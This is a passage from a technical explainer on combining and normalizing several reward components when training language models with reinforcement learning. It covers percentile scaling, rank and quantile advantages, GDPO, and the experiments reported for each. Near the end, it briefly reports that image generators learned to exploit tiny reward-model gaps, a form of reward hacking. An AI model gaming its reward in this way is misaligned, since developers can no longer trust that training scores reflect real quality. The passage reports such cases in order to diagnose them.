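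*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) tested symlog predictions, a form of squashing, in PPO. They greatly improved Atari results when reward clipping was off. When the returns were already in a reasonable range, PPO with symlog did worse than plain PPO.

DreamerV3 separately controls the size of the policy's updates with percentile scaling. According to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the code keeps running estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns and divides the advantages by the difference between them. A floor on this divisor prevents tiny differences from becoming huge advantages.

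Outliers affect percentiles much less than they affect a standard deviation. In the whitening example, a single score of 100 more than tripled the standard deviation, but it would barely change the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered a percentile rule that would scale the targets so that a chosen share of them, such as 95%, falls between −1 and 1. They warned against requiring all the targets to fall in that range, since one outlier would then shrink the rest.

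Before adding reward components together, developers could divide each one by the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles, or by a fixed floor if that distance is smaller. This would be less sensitive to outliers than ordinary whitening, but it wouldn't limit rare penalties. If a safety grader penalizes 1% of responses and gives the rest 0, both percentiles are 0, so the penalty is divided by the floor. With a floor of 1, a penalty of 25 would enter the sum at full size.

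### Ranks within a group

Evolution strategies, which train a model by making many random variations of its parameters, scoring each one, and moving towards the variations that scored well, have long used ranking. It prevents one extreme score from deciding the direction of a whole step. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) replaces the scores with fixed values that depend only on rank, so any transform of the scores that keeps their order leaves training unchanged. The absolute values of these replacements add up to 1, which keeps them from interfering with the learning rate. In practice, the exact values made little difference as long as they rose with rank.

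A common ranking formula, given in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026), is rank/N − 0.5 for N variations. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 become −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) attributes the benefit of ranking to this reduction in the effect of outliers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) tries each random change in both directions and, instead of ranking all the scores, keeps only which direction scored higher, as 1 or −1, with 0 for a tie.

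Reward models give a second reason for ranking, because they learn from comparisons. They are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, therefore replace GRPO's advantage with one based only on rank. The best response in a group gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

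In this formula the best response has rank 1. The experiments used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on summarization, chat and instruction following in groups of eight, with a single reward model in each run. GPT-5 compared their responses with those of GRPO models at the same training step. The 8-billion-parameter model won 52% to 61% of the summarization comparisons and 46% to 59% of the chat ones. The ranked runs also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

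Some of the faster convergence comes from larger updates. With eight responses, the squared advantages are on average 1.71 times GRPO's, so the policy moves further at the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues show this and connect it to the faster convergence. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would help separate the effect of ranking from that of larger updates.

*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) uses ranks to give advantages a bell-curve distribution. Each response gets Φ⁻¹((rank − 0.5)/N), where rank 1 is the lowest score, N is the group size and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a position on the standard bell curve. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, whereas a single outlier can reach 2.65 under GRPO.

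Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with this ranking rule and a second rule that divides credit unevenly among a response's tokens. The ranking rule alone scored 65.3, 77.6 and 52.8 on three benchmarks, against 65.1, 76.2 and 48.8 for GRPO, so the gain was clear on only one or two of them. The full method, with both rules, did better on all three, but it fell below the untrained model on the two remaining benchmarks, dropping from 54.1 to 45.6 on one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method struggles when correct answers are rare, though they didn't test the ranking rule separately on those two.

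### Quantiles against a reference

A rank compares a response with the others in its group, while a quantile compares it with a fixed set, such as the starting model's responses to the same prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) sets the reward to the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than the response being rewarded. If 8 out of 10 score no higher, the reward is 0.8, whatever the reward model's scale.

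They chose quantiles for a mathematical reason. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β the penalty's coefficient, then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. That constant is an average over all possible responses, and a few very high rewards can dominate it. For bell-shaped rewards and a β of 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10⁴⁰ samples. A response's quantile is the share of reference responses it beats. Quantiles are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so the constant has an exact value, β(e^(1/β) − 1), and the policy can learn from stored responses one at a time, without sampling new groups. At a β of 0.1, training at first makes a response more likely only if it beats about 77% of the reference responses.

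Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with others that learn from stored data, including DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. They trained 225 models per method. With Llama 8B, their best model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 50.6% on one dataset, compared with 47.7% for DPO, and 49.8% on another, compared with 39.4% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, the methods performed about equally well. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, their method's average pass rate was 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The results support using quantiles as a training signal, but each run used only one reward, so the experiments did not test whether quantiles balance several components. They also did not include a comparison with GRPO.

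A quantile would suit that purpose fairly well. If the reference scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the four reward-model scores become 0.69, 0.31, 0.98 and 0.84. Once the verifier's score is added, the two correct answers score highest, much as they do with a sigmoid. The offset problem also disappears, because each prompt has its own reference set.

The main weakness is that the component saturates once the policy improves enough that nearly every response beats the whole reference set, because all the quantiles are then close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference model periodically. A small reference set also makes the scores coarse. On one dataset they used a single reference response per prompt, so the quantile showed only whether a response scored at least as high as that one.

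### Ties under pass/fail rewards

Ranks and quantiles need a rule for equal scores, and a pass/fail verifier produces equal scores in every group of three or more. Breaking these ties by position in the list would be harmful. In a group of eight with four correct answers, Choi and colleagues' formula would give the correct ones 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29 based only on their order. If all eight were wrong, one would get 2 and another −2, whereas GRPO would make no update. Choi and colleagues designed their method for reward models, whose scores rarely tie exactly.

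Chen and colleagues give tied responses the average of their values, and give everyone 0 if the whole group ties. This is safe, but ranking then adds no information about a single pass/fail reward. With two distinct scores and a mean of zero, it can only scale all the advantages in a group by the same factor. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the correct one gets 1.53 instead of GRPO's 2.65 and the rest get −0.22 instead of −0.38, so the advantages shrink to 58% of their GRPO size. With four correct answers, they shrink to only 77%. Relative to an evenly split group, a single correct answer to a hard question therefore gets a smaller advantage than it does under GRPO, which fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion about rare correct answers.

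Ranking can also weaken a verifier in a combined reward, because tied responses get the average of their ranks. If the code converts both components in the four-response group to ranks between 0 and 1, each correct answer gets 0.83 from the verifier and each wrong one gets 0.17. The verifier's gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.67, and wrong response 3 ties with correct response 1 for the highest combined reward. It is better to rank only the component whose scale is hard to control and leave the verifier as it is.

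If a pass/fail verifier's reward is replaced by its quantile among reference responses, the verifier has the least influence on the hardest questions. A pass always gets 1, since no reference response scores higher. A fail gets the share of reference responses that also failed. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, a fail gets 0.9, only 0.1 less than a pass. Giving half credit for ties makes the gap 0.5 at every pass rate. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version of their quantile method for rewards with only a few possible values.

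### When the gaps are small

Clipping removes differences beyond the limit, and squashing compresses them. Ranking discards the size of every difference, which matters most when the differences are trivial. Suppose two correct answers have reward-model scores of 2.00 and 2.01, and two wrong ones have 2.02 and 2.03. If these scores are added unchanged to the verifier's, they barely affect the update. After ranking, the reward model contributes 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, exactly as it would for scores of −3, 0, 2 and 5. The first correct answer now ties with the last wrong one because of a gap of 0.03, at which the reward model would pick the wrong answer 51% of the time.

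GRPO already discards the overall size of the differences in a group's total reward, but it keeps the sizes of the components relative to one another. Ranking a component within the group discards those relative sizes too, so a group of equally good responses gets the same spread of ranks as a group with a real gap. Choi and colleagues amplify small differences deliberately because they consider a reward model's ordering reliable. That assumption is reasonable when scores differ by several points but poor when they differ by 0.03, and relying on it does more harm when the amplified noise competes with a verifier. A sigmoid or a quantile against a reference distribution keeps small gaps small, so neither lets this noise compete with the verifier in groups where the verifier's scores vary.

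Bai and colleagues try to keep some of the size information while still using ranks. They sort a component's scores and measure the gap between each pair of neighbours:

gap = ln(1 + difference/(β × s))

Here s is the distance between the component's 25th and 75th percentiles over the whole batch, and β sets the strength of the compression. Each gap takes a share of the distance between the lowest and highest response in proportion to its compressed size, and the code then converts the resulting positions to a bell curve. If β × s is 1 and the scores are −1, 1, 2 and 40, the largest gap takes 67% of the distance, compared with 93% on the raw scale and a third under ranking. Tied responses have a gap of 0, so they get the same position.

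In a test on a smaller model related to Meituan's LongCat-Flash, adding this step to GDPO, which normalizes each component within the group, raised scores on six of seven benchmarks by 0.3 to 3.5 points and lowered the seventh by 1.7. However, the shares always add up to the whole distance, even when the gaps are tiny. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 have equal gaps, so each gap gets a third of the distance, and the four responses land exactly where plain ranking would put them.

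## What changes when each component is normalized separately within a group?

Per-component normalization gives every reward component the same spread within a group before summing them, so no component can dominate just because its scores vary more. It uses the group's own mean and standard deviation, unlike whitening, and preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between a component's scores, unlike ranking. The best-known version is GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA released in January 2026 and published at ICML the same year.

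### The algorithm

GDPO changes how GRPO calculates the advantage and leaves the rest of the method alone. The training code works in three steps:

1. For each component, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Response i then has a standardized score zᵢₖ on component k.
2. It multiplies each standardized score by the component's nominal weight and adds the results: Sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + … + wₙzᵢₙ.
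3. It subtracts the mean of S over the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation of S over the whole batch.

GDPO equalizes the components' spread before it applies the weights, so a component with a weight of 2 has twice the influence of one with a weight of 1 in every group where both vary. This makes it easier to control each component's influence through its weight. Chen and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about images with the help of knowledge graphs, gradually raise the weight of the graph-based reward during training.

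Liu and colleagues add 0.0001 to each standard deviation in their code, so a component that has the same value across the whole group contributes 0 instead of causing an error.

In the four-response group, the verifier gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the reward model gives 1, −1, 4 and 2. With both weights at 1, the first two steps of GDPO give these sums:

| Response | Verifier, standardized | Reward model, standardized | GDPO's sum | Raw total minus mean |
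|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | −0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | −1.39 | −0.39 | −2 |
| 3 (wrong) | −1 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 4 (wrong) | −1 | 0.28 | −0.72 | 0 |

A correct answer now ranks first and a wrong one last, but wrong response 3 still ranks above correct response 2 because the verifier's and reward model's scores conflict in this group and now have equal influence. Under GRPO, the advantages have a correlation of −0.71 with the verifier's scores and 0.98 with the reward model's. Under GDPO, both correlations are 0.29, so training on this question pushes weakly towards correct answers and equally weakly towards answers the reward model scores highly.

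Developers who want correctness to take priority can raise the verifier's weight. Under GDPO, response 2 overtakes response 3 once that weight exceeds 1.39, whereas under the raw sum it must exceed 5.

GDPO also guarantees that every correct answer in a group scores above every wrong one if the verifier's weight is large enough. In a group of G responses, two standardized scores on the same component can differ by at most √(2G), while a pass and a fail differ by at least 2 on the standardized verifier. If the reward model has a weight of 1, a verifier weight above √(G/2) is therefore enough, whatever the scale of the reward model. That threshold is 1.41 for groups of four, 2 for groups of eight and 2.83 for groups of 16.

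### Why the last step covers the whole batch

If n standardized components are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √n, so a run with four components would have advantages twice as large as a run with one. The batch step brings the standard deviation back to 1 by division. Subtracting the batch mean has no effect, because each group's sums already average 0. Liu and colleagues also trained without the batch step, and some of those runs failed to converge.

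The code could instead divide each group's sums by that group's own standard deviation, as GRPO does with its totals. The four-response group would then get advantages of 1.25, −0.67, 0.67 and −1.25, as if its two components together clearly separated better responses from worse ones. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the update from such a group small.

Suppose half the groups in a batch look like the four-response group, where the components conflict. In the other half they agree, because the reward model gives both correct answers the same high score and both wrong answers the same low one. The normalized components sum to 2 or −2 in the groups where they agree, and the standard deviation of the sums over the batch is 1.47. Dividing by this gives final advantages of 1.36 and −1.36 in those groups, and between −0.49 and 0.49 in the groups where the components conflict. GRPO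 would give the advantages in both kinds of group a standard deviation of 1.

The same property helps when two components nearly cancel. In the earlier example with verifier scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and shortness scores of 0, 0.1, 1 and 1, GRPO gave response 2 an advantage of 1.73 because of a difference of 0.1 in shortness. GDPO's sums for that group are −0.10, 0.11, 0 and 0, so the group has almost no effect on the update unless the components also nearly cancel in most of the batch. Hu and colleagues show that their correlation-based denominator can replace the one in the batch step, but they don't claim that this generally improves on GDPO.

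### Unequal spread and lost resolution

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO mainly because of lost resolution, where responses with different combinations of scores end up with the same advantage. This can happen even when every component has the same scale. Unequal spread is a different fault, which lets one component decide the update. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning sheet music into programs, puts this second fault first and adopts GDPO because high-variance components can dominate the advantage even when several components have substantial weight.

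The simplest case has two responses and two pass/fail rewards:

| Totals | What differs between the responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One reward | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | Both rewards | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | One reward | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | Each passes a different check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues argue that a response that beats the other on both rewards should produce a stronger signal than one that beats it on a single reward. GRPO gives both cases an advantage of 0.7071, while GDPO gives 1.4142 in the first case and 0.7071 in the second. These figures use a standard deviation that divides by the group size minus one. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to designing molecules, divides by the group size, which would give 2 and 1. The choice makes no practical difference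 to GDPO, because it multiplies the sums in every group by the same factor, which the batch step then removes.

The effect in this example isn't limited to combined rewards, because GRPO discards the size of the gap between two responses even when there is only one reward. Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would also make totals of 0 and 2 count for more than totals of 0 and 1. GDPO restores the distinction because it standardizes the components before adding them and doesn't rescale each group afterwards.

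*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), Apple's paper on training models to caption images, proves that a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total score once the other responses in the group are fixed, so every combination of component scores with the same total gets the same advantage. GDPO can give these combinations different advantages when a group has at least three responses and every component varies.

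In their illustration, two of the three responses have fixed scores of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). The third scores either (0.9, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.9), for a total of 1.4 in both cases. GRPO gives the third response an advantage of 1.40 and the other two −0.56 and −0.84 in both cases. GDPO's sums, in the same order, are 0.79, −0.16 and −0.63 when the third response scores (0.9, 0.5), and 0.76, −0.58 and −0.17 when it scores (0.5, 0.9). The third response's sum barely changes, while the other two change much more. GDPO gives the lowest sum to whichever of those two is strongest on the same component as the third response, because the third response outscores it there.

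### Do more distinct advantages mean better learning?

Liu and colleagues measured resolution by counting how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. They varied the number of responses while keeping two rewards, then varied the number of rewards while keeping four responses. GDPO produced the most sets in every setting, and its lead grew with the number of responses or rewards. GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation produced only slightly more than GRPO.

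A higher count doesn't show that the policy learns more, because the extra distinctions may not push it in a useful direction. Adding random noise to every reward would make almost every set of advantages different but teach the policy nothing. If the designers meant the sum to measure quality, two responses with the same total are equally good, and GRPO correctly treats them alike.

Liu and colleagues' summary for general readers describes the problem as a correct but wordy response and a short but wrong one getting identical scores. Suppose a group of four has one correct answer that is too long, two short wrong answers, and one wrong answer that is too long. GRPO gives the first three 0.58 each. GDPO improves on this by giving the correct answer 0.73 and the short wrong ones 0.42.

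But GDPO favours the correct answer only because correctness is rarer than shortness in this group. If two answers are correct but too long, one is short but wrong, and one is both long and wrong, the same arithmetic gives the short wrong answer 0.73 and the correct ones 0.42. GDPO still distinguishes between them, but ranks the wrong answer higher. Early in training, when correct answers are scarce and good formatting is common, favouring the rarer quality should usually help.

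One of Liu and colleagues' examples is also wrong. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three responses that each total 1, when the separate rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each reward produces non-zero standardized scores, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three responses get an advantage of 0. The training results are much better evidence for the method than the counts.

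### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues' most careful comparison covers tool calling, where the model has to pick the right external tools and supply the right inputs. They followed the settings of an earlier recipe called ToolRL. The training set had 4,000 examples, each with a reference answer. The rewards were the earlier format check, worth 0 or 1, and the correctness score from −3 to 3, which compares tool names, parameter names and their values with the reference. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per question, repeated each run five times, and tested the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark. The figures are averages over the five runs:

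| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

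GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for both models, but the gains are small compared with what GRPO had already achieved. On the smaller model, GRPO added 12.3 points of accuracy and GDPO added another 2.6. On the larger one, GDPO improved format by only 0.6 points. The benchmark averages are reported without the spread across the five runs, so it's hard to say how much a gain of that size means. The training curves do show the spread. In them, GDPO reached higher rewards on both components, and the time it took to learn the format varied more.

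### Why did GRPO without the division never learn the format?

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation is a simpler change than GDPO. Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, which Liu and colleagues mention, had already dropped the division for a different reason: it enlarges the advantages of very easy and very hard questions the most.

Liu and colleagues attribute this variant's failure on format to instability. The division changes how much each prompt's group counts relative to the others, though not the balance between components within a group. This may be a more specific explanation for the failure, but they didn't test it.

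Consider two groups of four responses. In one, all the responses have the same correctness score, and two of them have the right format. In the other, all the responses have the same format, and two have a perfect tool call while two have a completely wrong one. The advantages look like this:

| Method | Group where only format differs | Group where only correctness differs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |
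| GRPO without the division | ±0.5 | ±3 |
| GDPO before the batch step | ±1 | ±1 |

Without the division, the correctness group influences the policy six times as strongly as the format group. The policy can learn format without interference in groups where correctness scores are tied, but this variant gives those groups little weight.

The final figure of 0% is also lower than the untrained model's 4.74%, so the policy moved away from the format instead of just failing to learn it. That could happen if the best tool calls early in training tended to come from badly formatted responses. Once well-formatted responses become very rare, all the responses in almost every group get the same format reward, and that reward can no longer move the policy back toward the format.

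*SAW* (2026), a paper on changing reward weights during training, reports a result that fits this account. On the same ToolRL task, with ordinary GRPO and equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. GRPO passes on format differences at full size in groups where correctness has stopped varying, so format can still improve. A direct test would be to repeat the run without dividing by the group's standard deviation and with the format reward multiplied by six.

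The failed run also helps with a weakness in the main comparison. Unlike GRPO, GDPO both normalizes each component separately and uses the batch's standard deviation for the final division, and the second change might help by itself. One paper in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of the papers behind its training library, reports better results than GRPO from scaling rewards by the batch's standard deviation and averaging the loss over all tokens.

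Liu and colleagues did not train with summed rewards and batch scaling, which would separate the effect of batch scaling from that of normalizing each component. GRPO without the division comes close to this control, since batch scaling only multiplies all the advantages in a batch by one number and keeps their proportions. It failed on format, which suggests that GDPO succeeded there because of separate normalization, not batch scaling. Liu and colleagues ran no such control on the mathematics or coding tasks.

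### Mathematics

In the mathematics runs, which rewarded correct answers and responses within 4,000 tokens, the largest differences in final accuracy came on the 2024 AIME, where Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question:

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
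| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

The smallest model's 6.3-point gain is relative to GRPO, not to the starting model, which scored 29.8% before this training. GDPO kept nearly all of that accuracy while cutting the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%. GRPO lost more accuracy and left more responses over the limit than GDPO did. This is an improvement for a developer who wants shorter reasoning, but it isn't evidence that GDPO made the model better at hard mathematics.

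The AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, which is more than the gain for either of the two larger models (2.9 and 2.3 points). This comparison also has no repeated runs, unlike the tool-calling experiment.

The smallest model scored 0.5 to 4.5 points higher under GDPO on all four of the other benchmarks. The larger models' results were mixed, with no difference above 0.9 points. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.9% on MATH under GDPO and 94.1% under GRPO, and the Qwen model scored 84.3% under GDPO and 85.2% under GRPO on AMC problems.

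The length results are more consistent than the accuracy results. GDPO left fewer responses over the limit in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, as expected for a reward that has nearly saturated. If one response in a group of 16 exceeds the limit and half the answers are correct, the length reward has about half the spread of the correctness reward, and so about half the influence under GRPO. GDPO gives the two rewards equal influence, so the rare overlong response gets a much larger penalty.

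### Coding with two rewards and with three

In their coding experiments, Liu and colleagues compared training with two and three reward components. They trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the fraction of test cases that the code passed. Another gave 1 for a response within the length limit, but only if the code passed every test. The three-reward runs added a reward of 1 for code that ran without a compilation or runtime error.

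Each cell below gives the GRPO figure and then the GDPO figure:

| Benchmark | Tests passed, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Over the length limit, three rewards | Code with errors, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2%, 68.3% | 68.1%, 67.8% | 11.2%, 8.5% | 20.3%, 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2%, 65.8% | 65.6%, 65.6% | 19.3%, 15.8% | 3.9%, 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1%, 71.2% | 69.5%, 69.4% | 16.9%, 13.6% | 2.5%, 1.8% |
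| Taco | 45.1%, 48.4% | 44.4%, 45.1% | 14.7%, 10.6% | 30.0%, 28.0% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed 2.5 points more tests than GRPO on average and produced about as many overlong responses. With three rewards, the average difference in tests passed was less than 0.1 points, but GDPO produced 3.4 points fewer overlong responses and 1.4 points fewer programs with errors.

Adding the third reward also lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 3.3 points on Taco and less on the others, while GRPO's pass rate rose on three of the four. A plausible reason for GDPO's drop is that equal weights give each component the same influence, so each new component reduces the influence of the others. If the components are uncorrelated, each has an effective weight of 0.71 when there are two and 0.58 when there are three. The third reward did sharply reduce the error rate as intended, from 13.2%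 to 2.5% on CodeContests under GDPO. Developers who care mainly about passing tests would need to raise the weight of the pass-rate component when they add others.

### What did other groups find?

The clearest independent test of GDPO is the ablation by Pan and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter model to lay out slides. An ablation removes one part of a method and measures the effect. They used groups of eight responses and four rule-based rewards, for the slide's aspect ratio, empty space, overlapping elements and visual balance. They also used reward shaping, which converts each raw measurement into a score between 0 and 1 with thresholds and smooth curves, and they compared the methods with and without it:

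| Training | Slides within 5% of 16:9 | Empty space | Overlaps | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 |
| GRPO with shaping | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 |
| GDPO with shaping | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 |
| GRPO without shaping | 77% | 0.068 | 0.144 | 0.963 |
| GDPO without shaping | 84% | 0.039 | 0.136 | 1.277 |

Lower numbers are better in the last three columns. In both comparisons, GDPO improved the aspect ratio and reduced overlaps but made the slides less balanced. Its effect on empty space was large without shaping and negligible with it. This looks more like a trade-off among the four goals than an improvement on all of them, although the total reward also rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.35 with shaping.

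The shift was apparently worthwhile. Experienced annotators gave the GDPO model's slides an average of 3.56, compared with 3.44 for GRPO and 3.31 for the untrained model. They also said distorted aspect ratios affected their judgments most, and GDPO improved that measure more than any other. But the 0.12 gain over GRPO is small, given that annotators often disagreed by up to a point, and each setting has only one figure, with no measure of spread across repeated runs.

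Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect when training a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images. Their three rewards, each between 0 and 1, came from language models acting as judges. One measured how many of the caption's statements were correct and referred to something a person could point to. Another measured how much of a reference caption it covered, and the last rated the writing. With equal weights, the results were:

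| Training | DCScore (correct and complete) | CaptionQA (useful for answering questions) | CapArena (preferred in comparisons) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

GRPO made the model worse than it was before training on all three benchmarks. Ye and colleagues blame GRPO's difficulty in learning fine-grained signals from rewards that behave differently. The caption lengths suggest a more concrete explanation. A short caption makes fewer claims and so fewer mistakes, which raises the correctness score. When they kept GDPO but removed their length rule, captions also shrank, to 81 tokens, and the DCScore fell to 39.0. The correctness reward probably dominated under GRPO in a similar way, but this is a guess because they don't report the spread of each reward.

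The three rewards already shared the same range of 0 to 1, so giving components equal ranges didn't protect the GRPO run.

### Adoption in training libraries

Developers can now switch to GDPO without writing much code. Liu and colleagues released versions for verl, Hugging Face's TRL library and NVIDIA's NeMo RL, and NeMo RL added official support in March 2026. In TRL, a developer changes one setting from "sum_then_normalize" to "normalize_then_sum". Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still lists "sum_then_normalize" as the default.

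Some reward functions return no score for prompts they don't apply to. NVIDIA's code for TRL replaces each missing score with 0 before it calculates the mean and standard deviation. If the function returns no scores for a whole group, every response ties at 0 and the component drops out, as it should. If only some responses in a group are missing scores, the code treats them as having scored 0, which is the midpoint of a scale from −3 to 3.

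Several research groups have adopted GDPO for different tasks. *APE* (2026) trains models to improve prompts for image generators, using GRPO when there is a single reward and GDPO when there are several. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent. This shows that the method is popular and easy to apply, but these papers mostly adopt it because of Liu and colleagues' argument, so they add little evidence that it works better than GRPO.

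Normalizing each component separately has limits in tasks with many steps. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to talk with people who need care, treats GDPO as the strongest existing baseline for training with several rewards. It points out that GDPO combines the rewards from all the turns of a conversation into one score before normalizing, so the normalized score doesn't show which turn earned them.

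GDPO still adds the components together before the policy learns from them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that this implicitly weights the rewards, and that conflicting goals can still interfere with each other in a single update.

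## When does giving every component equal influence backfire?

Equal influence helps only when the differences in every component are worth learning from. Some differences are grading noise, and others are real but too small for the designers to care about. Normalizing each component enlarges both until they count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

### Noise in the second decimal place

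Suppose the verifier again gives the four responses 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a learned grader rates their style from 0 to 1 as 0.71, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.72. A grader like this could easily move by 0.01 if it scored the same response again. The table compares GRPO on the summed rewards with GDPO before its batch step, with both weights at 1:

| Response | Verifier | Style | GRPO advantage | Style, standardized | GDPO's sum |
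|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.01 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | −1.34 | −0.34 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | 0.73 | −0.99 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0.72 | −1.01 | 0.45 | −0.55 |

Style has almost no influence under GRPO because its spread is 0.011, compared with 0.50 for the verifier. GDPO multiplies the style differences by about 90 and the correctness differences by 2. A style gap of 0.03 is then enough to rank response 3, which is wrong, above response 2, which is correct.

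Pure noise raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally often, so its effect averages out over many groups, but it weakens the signal at each step. When GDPO combines one informative component with one noisy one, half the variance of its sums is noise, and with three noisy ones the share rises to three quarters.

When all four answers are wrong, GRPO also turns the style differences into full-size advantages, whatever the style weight. GDPO handles this case better because its last division uses the whole batch. With a style weight of 0.1, advantages in an all-wrong group are about a tenth the size of those in a group where the verifier's scores vary. Designers who know which component is noisy can therefore limit its effect by giving it a small weight.

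The number of scores the code standardizes together limits how large a single advantage can get. With four scores, an advantage can be at most 1.73, but with 200 it can reach 14.1. In the agent training that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* analyses, the code pooled every step of four attempts, up to 200 scores, and the measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction.

Several papers report harm from dividing a single reward by its group's spread, and GDPO applies the same division to every component:

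- *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that under GRPO the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to its reward variance, other things being equal. A prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a hundred times the minimum error.
- *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) estimated its rewards by sampling, which left errors with a variance of about 0.00001. In groups whose true rewards were identical, the division multiplied those errors by about 300, and training failed. Subtracting the group mean without dividing fixed it.
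- *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the effect "illusory advantage" in image generators, where a reward model gives near-identical scores to a group of images and the generator learns to exploit the tiny gaps.
- *GARDO* (2025), also on image generators, found that dropping the division reduced reward hacking and improved scores on rewards not used in training. It did not solve the problem alone.

But dropping the division isn't always safe, because small differences can be real, as the format differences were in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment.

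Verma tried normalizing each reward component separately on a search agent with 4 billion parameters and gave up after four runs. The reward had five components: answer accuracy, grounding, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. None of the runs beat an earlier one that summed the components and rewarded good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma thinks the components were correlated, so their separate signals partly cancelled, and that the accuracy signal was diluted.

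Equal weighting could plausibly dilute accuracy, which would have an effective weight of only 0.45 among five equally weighted, uncorrelated components. Components can also cancel each other when they conflict, though not merely because they are correlated. Accuracy and cost can conflict because an agent that searches more tends to answer better but cost more. The evidence is thin, however, because one run crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and the method was a different algorithm with the same initials as GDPO.

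### Differences the designers wanted to keep

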